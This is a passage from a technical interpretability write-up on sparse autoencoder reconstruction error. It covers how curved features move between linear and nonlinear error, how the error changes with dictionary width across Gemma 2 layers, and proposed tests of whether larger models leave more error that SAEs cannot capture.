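Curved features are the hardest to assign to either the linear or the nonlinear error. If an SAE hasn't learned a curved feature at all, and the feature has its own dimensions, a linear map can recover it whatever its shape. If the SAE covers the curve with several latents, each active on a short stretch, the error depends on the distance to the nearest latent's direction, which isn't a linear function of the activation. A curved feature could therefore move from the linear to the nonlinear error as the dictionary widens, which would help keep the nonlinear error flat even as the SAE improved.

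One way to test this is to choose a feature known to be curved, such as a circle of weekdays, and measure both parts of the error on tokens where it is active. Another is to vary L0 and width together. The lasting linear error should fall as L0 rises if it comes from dense signals, but should change mainly with width if it comes from unlearned rare concepts.

### Wider dictionaries and larger models

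The evidence that part of the remainder persists in wider dictionaries comes mainly from two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In both, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at a fixed L0. At the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined (5 and 19 in the smaller model, 9 and 31 in the larger), the error fell somewhat with width. They are uncertain about this decrease because Gemma Scope has few SAEs for those layers. A constant nonlinear error may therefore be typical only of middle layers.

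Even for the two middle layers, the claim that an unexplained remainder persists beyond a million latents is an extrapolation, and it covers only one SAE design at a fixed L0. Differences in training budget between the Gemma Scope SAEs could also make the remainder look more permanent than it is.

Far less is known about whether the remainder grows with the size of the subject model. Engels and colleagues studied only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B had SAEs of two widths, too few to fit a floor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers models of up to 70 billion parameters and reports that SAEs with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. But those SAEs had only four latents per activation entry, so concepts they hadn't learned could account for much of that error, and the paper doesn't split the error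 into linear and nonlinear parts.

Larger models in OpenAI's GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error. Their extra error at a given number of latents could come from rare concepts that a wide enough dictionary would learn, or from a larger nonlinear error.

Researchers could run a direct test on the matched SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 without training new ones. The regression needs more data for larger models because their activations have more entries. Engels and colleagues used about 42 training activations per entry, and keeping that ratio would prevent a poor fit from making linear error look nonlinear. If the nonlinear share at a given L0 rose with model size and stayed flat as the dictionaries widened, that would be the first good evidence that larger models contain more that SAEs of this kind can't capture.
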